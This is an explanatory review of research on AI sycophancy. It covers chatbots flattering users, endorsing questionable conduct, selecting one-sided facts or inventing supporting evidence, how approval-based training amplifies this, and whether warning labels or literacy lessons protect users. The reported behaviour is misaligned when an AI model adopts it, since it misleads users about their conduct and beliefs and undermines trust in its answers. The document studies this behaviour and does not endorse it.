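# Can warnings and training protect people from AI that flatters and agrees with them?

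## Agreeable AI, and what it would mean to protect a user from it

AI chatbots tend to side with their users and praise them more than they should, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical exchange. A user has been pretending to be broke and unemployed to a girlfriend of two years, and asks GPT-4o, then one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, whether that was wrong. The model answers that it was not, calling the conduct "unconventional" and attributing it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

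That answer contains no factual error that anyone could look up. This is partly why sycophancy is hard to guard against, and it affects whether warning or teaching people about it can help.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user beyond what the facts or good advice warrant. A chatbot that confirms a correct sum is not being sycophantic. To measure sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first judge whether the user's claim deserves support, and count agreement as a fault only when the claim does not deserve it. An agreeable chatbot is one that is sycophantic, whether by default or because someone instructed it to be.

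Some agreement is easy to check. If a user believes that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees, an atlas will show that both are wrong. Approval of a person's conduct or self-image can't be checked this way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy and point out that it can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you," it flatters the person by rejecting their statement.

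In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues measured such approval without deciding who is right. They took 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the poster is at fault, using only those in which the voters had cleared the poster. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. A model that judged consistently should clear only one party. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs, with Claude and Gemini models lowest at 15%.

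Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the behavior persists in newer ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4-mini on survey questions where the user had already stated an opinion. With no special instructions, the model sided with the user 71.7% of the time. When it was told to put accuracy first, the figure fell to 54.8%.

Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, while only one dealt with unspoken flattery of the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback. Almost all of the 106 experts they surveyed thought sycophancy was a significant problem, and most counted unearned praise as sycophancy, but they disagreed about softened criticism and a reassuring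 tone. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise from agreement, since a chatbot can reject a user's position and still lavishly praise the user's intelligence. A warning has to name a behavior to watch for, and a user watching for "you're right" may miss a tactful omission.

### Why training on approval produces it

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with a high score, or reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that in such comparisons, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

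Raters' mild preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect in an idealized form of training, which multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The answer's reward is r, and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. If a chatbot endorses a false belief half the time, and endorsing answers score one point higher than correcting ones, training with β at 1 raises endorsements from 50% to 73%. If it starts out endorsing the belief only 1% of the time, the same training raises endorsements to less than 3%. This kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so it has little effect when the model was nearly certain to correct the user.

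Researchers still dispute how strongly raters prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large sets of human comparisons and found that the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often widest where the user deserved agreement. They also tested personalization and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Rater approval therefore looks like one cause among several, though by the arithmetic above, even a small margin could matter.

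In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts part of the blame on a new training signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

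### The proposed protections

The simplest protection is an AI disclosure, a notice stating only that the user is talking to an AI. A sycophancy warning goes further and states that the AI may agree with users even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested both as banners above a chat window in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They report that legislators are considering such labels, especially to protect minors.

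Other possible protections come from older research on persuasion. Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that it will try to influence them. Inoculation adds a weakened example of the misleading argument and a refutation of it, by analogy with a vaccine. A booster is a later reminder meant to restore an effect that has faded. Prebunking is inoculation against misinformation that people have not yet met. Some psychologists use the word more broadly, and the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* applies it to any attempt to counter misinformation in advance.

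Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics and how to cope with them, such as a shopper's knowledge that a salesman works on commission. AI literacy lessons aim to teach the equivalent about chatbots. For example, Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, showed participants a short video about AI and its tendency toward sycophancy, then gave one group a second video on monitoring the AI's agreement and their own bias, with five ways of prompting more critically. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, use the term "AI literacy" more broadly, for a brief notice that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may select their facts, which is a forewarning by the definition above.

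The older methods may not transfer easily to agreeable chatbots. Inoculation depends on "threat", which *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* defines as the recognition that a position one holds is vulnerable to influence. An agreeable chatbot supports the user's position rather than attacking it. Persuasion knowledge teaches people to ask what the other party wants, but Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) stress in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot, unlike a human flatterer, has no self-interest to detect. The company behind the chatbot may have one, but it is less natural to suspect that during a personal conversation.

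### Four meanings of "protected"

A user protected by a warning might notice that the chatbot is agreeing with them, think less of it, use it less, or be less influenced by what it says. Researchers measure these effects separately. Perception measures are users' ratings of the AI, such as its objectivity, trustworthiness or quality. Influence measures record the user's belief, confidence, intention or choice after the conversation.

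An invented example shows how much they can differ. Ruth walked out of her brother's wedding after a quarrel and wonders whether to apologize. She rates her own behavior 4 on a scale from 1 (in the wrong) to 7 (in the right). Then she talks it over with an agreeable chatbot. Here is how she would answer afterwards, with and without a sycophancy warning on the screen.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
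| Noticed that the chatbot was taking her side | No | Yes |
| Rating of its objectivity, 1 to 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Plans to use it again | Every week | Once a month |
| Rating of her own behavior, 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The warning led Ruth to rate the chatbot lower, but she still accepts its arguments that her brother started it and that anyone would have left, which is the part he would care about. Once she has adopted those arguments, it hardly matters to her where she got them. Her plan to use the chatbot less will help somewhat, because she will have fewer such conversations over a year, but each one will influence her just as much.

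Real users' ratings of an AI can also differ without a detectable difference in how much it influences them. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people a reply to an imagined personal dilemma, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. An AI had written all of the replies. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but a flattering reply shifted their view of who was right by about as much, with no significant difference between the groups. Naveed and Fain found that users who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first chatbot rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, while the share of people who changed their opinion did not differ detectably. With 200 participants spread over four chatbots, the study could rule out only large differences in opinion change.

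Users may not notice that a chatbot is being agreeable, either. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in experiments there rated agreeable and non-agreeable chatbots equally objective, perhaps because the chatbots seldom told users outright that they were right and expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language. Some users do notice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined Reddit discussions in which users described comparing several chatbots or testing one for consistency. But they also found that people coping with trauma or isolation often seek affirming answers, so noticing the agreement does not necessarily lead people to use a chatbot less.

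### Telling good advice from bad

A warning that makes people harder to persuade can still do harm. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice in eight conversations out of ten and mere flattery in the other two. A user who follows all of it makes two mistakes. If a warning leads the user to reject half of the sound advice and half of the flattery, they make five mistakes, because they reject four pieces of sound advice and still accept one piece of flattery. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, calls rejecting good advice under-reliance and accepting bad advice over-reliance.

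The user needs discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, rather than more distrust of all advice. The same distinction appears in research on fake news. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, warn that a lesson in skepticism can lower belief in both the false claim that 5G towers cause COVID-19 and the true claim that vaccines protect against serious illness. Since most people meet more true news than false, such a lesson could do more harm than good. Their remedy is to measure separately how well people's ratings sort true items from false ones and how willing people are to call anything true.

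Doing the same for sycophancy requires a study in which some of the advice is good. Ibrahim and colleagues gave every participant the same agreeable chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether the banner would also have put people off a candid chatbot. When the advice concerns the user's own conduct, researchers also have to decide what good advice would be before they can score how well people judge it.

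### How to read the numbers

Studies in this field usually report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 puts the average member of the higher group above about 84% of the lower group. A d of 0.1 puts that person above about 54%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* gives a d of 1.12 for the gap between people's accuracy ratings of true and false news. By comparison, the sycophancy warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by a d of 0.11.

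A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the confidence intervals calculated would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the study has not established an effect, but there may still be one, and a wide interval may include effects large enough to matter.

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot later pick whichever test gives the result they want. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered a rule that a result on their influence measures would support "no meaningful effect" only if its confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. With the sycophancy warning on screen, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of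 0.03. By the researchers' rule, this result is inconclusive. The warning may have had no effect on that belief, or it may have helped slightly more than the smallest amount they had set out to detect.

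## How far agreeable chatbots change what people think and do

A sycophancy warning can at best undo the influence a chatbot's agreement has on its user, so it can achieve little if that influence is small. Researchers have measured this influence in personal conflicts, political discussions, number puzzles and decisions about money. Their results differ, partly because they did not all compare the agreeable chatbot with the same thing.

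### Personal conflicts

In their *Science* study of social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues counted how often chatbots approve of what users do before testing any effect on people. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

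That figure is a gap in percentage points. On the everyday questions, humans approved 39% of the time, and The Decoder reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. The average model therefore approved about 87% of the time. The models also sided with 51% of the posters whom voters had condemned, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had faulted the poster but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot in that experiment approved of users about as often as commercial chatbots do. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing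 they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, both on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences between those who met approval and those who met disapproval:

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about the quarrel than the chatbot did. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for people's belief that they were in the right and 0.25 for their willingness to repair the relationship. These effects are substantial for a single conversation, although the researchers had steered participants toward ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts where opinions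 could easily change.

The letters participants wrote to the other person showed the same pattern. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain their effect.

Warnings might help, because in one of the imagined-dispute experiments, approval influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective, and a sycophancy warning can lower ratings of objectivity. But the researchers measured those ratings without trying to change them, so people may have called the adviser objective because they liked its verdict.

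The larger difficulty is the chatbot used for comparison. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, it was instructed to be critical of the user but polite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. When they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o drafted each answer without being told to take a side, then removed any remaining validating language. In a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, those who talked once to the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.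 The *Science* results concern different outcomes, feeling in the right and wanting to apologize, so these findings do not contradict them outright. But they suggest that part of the difference in the *Science* results came from the critical chatbot making people reconsider.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used none. They discussed topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the agreeable chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, no less intellectually humble, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

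People in every group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice over the AI, but that preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, a warning about mistaken agreement is not well suited to preventing it, because these users had not adopted a false belief. The chatbot had made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

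### Politics and policy

People who discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to agree with them come away with slightly more extreme views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found this in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without either instruction, and a fourth talked with it about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and newer models from three companies.

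Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

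The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot supplies from the validation it offers. Each chatbot either agreed or disagreed with people, and either gave facts or didn't. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeable one left people more extreme than the disagreeable one, but there was no difference when they gave none. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on validation instead.

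This result bears on what a warning should tell people to look for. Compliments make the conversation pleasant, but the persuasion comes from a one-sided choice of facts, which a user who watches only for compliments can miss. Participants did not seem to notice that the facts were one-sided, since they rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Agreeable chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The three-week study found no such effect relative to a neutral chatbot.

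Naveed and Fain chose milder policy questions: social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They tested the accuracy-first chatbot, one without special instructions, one instructed to be moderately agreeable and one instructed to be strongly agreeable. The share of discussions in which participants changed their opinion ranged from 36% to 39% across the four chatbots, with no detectable difference between them.

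But that measure counts a change in either direction, so a chatbot that strengthens opinions and one that weakens them could produce the same figure. Participants moved further from the neutral midpoint in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 26% to 28% with the other three. The researchers did not report a test of this difference. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. These results are consistent with a small effect like the one Rathje and colleagues found, but they are far from proof of one.

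In a second study, this time of work rather than opinions, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, get feedback from one of the same four versions and revise. Users of the accuracy-first version added more text than users of the moderately agreeable one, but the quality of the final emails, as scored by an automated grader, did not differ significantly.

### Puzzles and paid decisions

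Agreement can also keep people from discovering that they are wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot. Someone who guessed that the numbers go up by two would learn nothing from 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 would show them that the guess was wrong.

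The study had 557 participants. When the numbers came from a prepared list of random even-number sequences, 29.5% of those who gave a final guess found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the numbers without special instructions, 5.9% did. Confidence fell by 57 points on average with the random sequences and rose by 5 with GPT-5.1. Participants did about as badly with a chatbot told to pick sequences that fitted their guess, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 10 points. These results broadly matched the predictions of the researchers' formal model of a rational user.

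Praise seems to have mattered less. When the researchers told the chatbot to validate the user's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about the numbers, 11.8% of participants found the rule. The main obstacle was apparently the choice of examples, much as it was the one-sided facts that persuaded people in the political experiments.

The fivefold difference in success needs some care, partly because it comes from an exploratory comparison. The researchers had planned to compare the ordinary chatbot with one that deliberately offered sequences contradicting the guess, and that gap was smaller, with success rates of 5.9% against 14.1%. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The experiment shows how much worse people do with confirming examples than with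 random ones, but because everyone used a chatbot, it can't show whether the ordinary one left them worse off than no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing comparison and got a result few experts had expected. The study used 30 decision tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill. In most tasks, participants' choices affected their pay. Each of 1,510 American adults completed ten tasks. They first stated their leaning, then either decided straight away or talked with a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. One of the two chatbots was set up to resemble ordinary consumer products. The other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

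The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's existing leaning. All 54 other models checked also favored the user's side, with no clear trend toward more sycophancy since 2024.

To test whether this agreement pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After people talked to the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. The estimated gap was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only evidence of a wider gap was borderline and came from one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected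 the chatbot to push people apart.

The more agreeable chatbot narrowed the gap between people by 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Its extra agreement therefore influenced people by cancelling most of the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect, but it did not make their choices more extreme than they would have been without a conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it still raised points that users had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The balance of arguments also predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did. Semafor reports a similar view from the data editor of the Financial Times, who argues that AI tends to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment (*AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds*, 2026).

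The more agreeable chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but apparently reduced their errors less. The problem was worse in the rule-discovery experiment, where people became more certain despite having learned nothing.

### What the agreeable chatbot is compared with

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears once their comparisons are set side by side.

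| Study | Subject | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Own past conflict | A critical chatbot | Feeling in the right 1.03 points higher out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, single conversation | Personal conflict | A neutral chatbot | No increase in blame, no loss of perspective-taking |
| Rathje and colleagues | Divisive political issues | A chat about pets | More extreme if told to agree, no significant rise without instructions |
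| Naveed and Fain | Milder policy questions | Other versions of the same chatbot | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |
| Batista and Griffiths | Number puzzle | Random examples | 5.9% success with the ordinary chatbot, against 29.5% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | No chat | Less extreme with the ordinary chatbot, no significant change with the more agreeable one |

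A critical chatbot influences people too, so comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical one measures their combined effect. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots produced a difference in extremity of about 5 points. Comparison with people who talked about pets showed that the agreeable chatbot accounted for only a little over half of that difference. The *Science* experiments had no such group, so an unknown share of the 1.03 points comes from the critical chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann make the same objection to those experiments.

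Comparison with a neutral chatbot can instead understate the effect. If users read a noncommittal reply as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found they often did, the neutral group also receives some agreement. Comparison with a group that has no conversation avoids both problems, but it can't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of everything else a chatbot provides, including useful information. No study here compared how people judged their own conflicts after an agreeable conversation with how they judged them after no conversation.

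The comparison between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one is the least informative for judging warnings. After Ruth, who walked out of her brother's wedding, reads a warning, her chatbot still agrees with her. The warning may lead her to discount its approval, and perhaps to consider her brother's side herself, but it does not supply the objections a critical chatbot would have raised. It is more realistic to hope that she ends up with roughly the opinion she would have held without the conversation. The gap a warning could close is therefore probably smaller than the one measured in the *Science* experiments.

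The choice of comparison doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Rathje and colleagues tested a chatbot told to side with the user, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, and both studies had a control group that nobody argued with. Yet only the political experiments found that people moved further in the direction they already leaned. The wording of the instructions may be one reason, and the subject is probably another. There are plenty of facts on either side of gun control, so a chatbot can select those that suit the user. On a tax calculation, the chatbot has information that most users lack, and users have money at stake.

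Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that agreement influences people more when their identity or self-image is involved, but their data can't settle this. The chatbot moderated choices about as much in the tasks with a moral side as in the others, but deciding how much of three dollars to give a stranger is very different from deciding whether one has wronged a friend.

The two studies' findings on ordinary chatbots are more alike than their titles suggest. Neither found that a chatbot without instructions to agree made people more extreme on average. Such a chatbot improved decisions in the economic tasks, so people would have lost that benefit if a warning had led them to ignore the chatbot.

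### Whether users prefer agreement

People generally prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated the quality of approving replies 9% to 15% higher than disapproving ones. In the two experiments where they knew the adviser was an AI, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it if it had approved of them. Rathje and colleagues also found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot received an average respect rating of 3.7 out of 5, against 4.5 for the strongly agreeable one.

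People also tend to prefer agreeable chatbots to neutral ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) picked the agreeable one, and they tended to say that it had understood them best or been the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to call their chosen chatbot's advice the most useful, and less likely than those who picked the challenging one to call the advice objective.

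People's preference for agreeable chatbots seems to stop at the level of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people rated the more agreeable chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one for usefulness (by 0.07 points out of 5) and enjoyment (by 0.03 points). They were also marginally less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the ordinary version of their chatbot and the two agreeable ones. Companies may already have tuned their products to about the amount of agreement users like.

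The way a chatbot agrees can also affect how much people trust it. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars found that agreement without flattery increased trust, while people's attitudes toward the cars barely changed. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun explains that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but participants often thought a chatbot more authentic when it kept a neutral tone and subtly shifted its opinion toward theirs.

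## What a user who knows about the bias should conclude

Most people in those experiments had no warning that the chatbot might be biased toward agreeing with them. A user who knows this still has to decide how much to believe the chatbot when it says "you're right." Researchers have built mathematical models of how a perfectly rational person would make that decision. No real user reasons this way, but the models show how much knowing about the bias could help people if they made full use of that knowledge.

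### A conversation in four steps

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure about some fact and discusses it with a chatbot for 100 rounds. Their example is whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation the safe answer is true, but the user starts at 50-50. Each round goes as follows:

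1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being worrying. If vaccines were dangerous, those chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With a probability called π, it gives whatever headline best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
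4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A worrying headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous than if they are safe (60% versus 40%), so it multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5, and a reassuring headline divides those odds by 1.5.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. A naive user, who assumes the chatbot chooses every headline impartially, becomes that sure after hearing 12 more worrying headlines than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), fewer than one user in a hundred became that sure. The proportion was significantly higher at every other value of π, even 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic (π = 1), half the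 users became certain of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they had happened to voice first.

Invented headlines would mislead people even if they were unrelated to the user's opinion. To separate this effect from the effect of agreeing with the user, the researchers ran a chatbot that made up headlines at random, at the same rate. It also produced false certainty, but significantly less often. Random headlines do not depend on what the user just said, so they do not build on her mistakes.

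### How true headlines can mislead

Limiting the chatbot to true headlines helped the naive user, but she still became certain of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when π was only 0.1.

In the simulation, only 40% of headlines are worrying, but a chatbot with two to choose from will have at least one worrying headline 64% of the time. If it always picks the headline that pleases the user, a user who keeps voicing worry will hear a true, worrying headline in 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot would report worrying headlines about as often (60%) if vaccines really were dangerous. The user therefore reasonably concludes that vaccines are dangerous, and she is wrong because she doesn't know about the headlines the chatbot left out.

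Once she is more than about 71% convinced of the danger, she voices worry so often that most of the headlines she hears are worrying. Each one convinces her further, so she voices worry even more often.

### The user who knows

The informed user in the simulation knows exactly how the chatbot works, including that it may invent headlines, but she does not know how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she jointly updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot. If the headlines keep matching what she has just said, she raises her estimate of π and gives the headlines less weight.

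This protects her almost completely. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the chart of informed users' results runs to 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, informed users still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upward, the rate declined because such constant agreement is easy to detect.

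The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. Anyone with well-judged confidence who is 99% sure of many things will be wrong about one in a hundred of them. By Bayes' rule, the informed user's rate of false certainty cannot exceed about 1% when averaged over all the chatbots she considers possible. Sycophancy can only change how those errors are distributed, with more of them occurring with a moderately sycophantic chatbot and fewer with a blatant one. But even a small rate affects many people when the number of users is large. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who observed that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

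They compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion" in economics, where a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge estimates the odds correctly but still convicts 30 innocent people, because the prosecutor chose what the judge would find out.

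Selection is also harder to detect than invention. When the researchers gave the informed user a chatbot limited to true headlines, she became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than the baseline at every π from 0.2 up. This chatbot misled her more effectively than the one that could invent headlines. They suspect that selection leaves fainter statistical traces. Even a truthful chatbot that always selects to please has no worrying headline to offer in 36% of rounds. In those rounds it contradicts a worried user, which makes it look more honest than it is.

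When π is high, the informed user learns to ignore the chatbot and stays near 50-50 on whether vaccines are safe. This protects her from a false belief, but she still doesn't learn the answer.

### Evidence made to fit the hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths explain sycophancy as a biased way of sampling evidence. In their model, a user assigns probabilities to several hypotheses, picks one in proportion to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot which one she picked. An unbiased chatbot would draw its next example from the world regardless of her choice. With enough of these examples, her belief would converge on the truth, provided the truth was among her hypotheses.

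A sycophantic chatbot gives a user the kind of examples she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She treats each example as new evidence about the world and updates her beliefs. Her reasoning is circular because the chatbot produced the examples by assuming the hypothesis they seem to confirm.

They prove that this exchange leaves users' average belief in each hypothesis unchanged. Across all the hypotheses users might name, the examples arrive in the proportions users already expected, so they cannot move the average. Individual users' beliefs do change, because each user keeps receiving examples that fit the hypothesis she named. If 100 users each start by giving the truth a 30% chance, about 30 will end up sure of the truth and about 70 sure of something false. The even split in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of an always sycophantic chatbot follows the same pattern.

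In this account, the user goes wrong only because she thinks the chatbot's examples are drawn from the world. Nobody lies, and she has no wish to be proved right. Batista and Griffiths do not model an informed user, but their equations imply that she should not change her mind at all if the chatbot would have produced the same examples whatever the truth was, because such examples carry no information about it. Their number-puzzle experiment tested only people who did not know about the bias.

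### How much a "you are right" is worth

Most chatbots fall between honest and purely automatic agreement, so the user needs to discount their agreement by the right amount. The following illustration comes from neither paper.

A chatbot agrees automatically with probability s. The rest of the time it judges the user's claim for itself, and it judges correctly 80% of the time. If the claim is true, the chatbot will say "you are right" with probability s + 0.8(1 − s). If the claim is false, it will say so with probability s + 0.2(1 − s). The first figure divided by the second is the factor by which one "you are right" should multiply the user's odds. For a user who starts at even odds and hears five agreements, each a separate judgment, the results are:

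| Rate of automatic agreement (s) | One agreement multiplies the odds by | Justified confidence after five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

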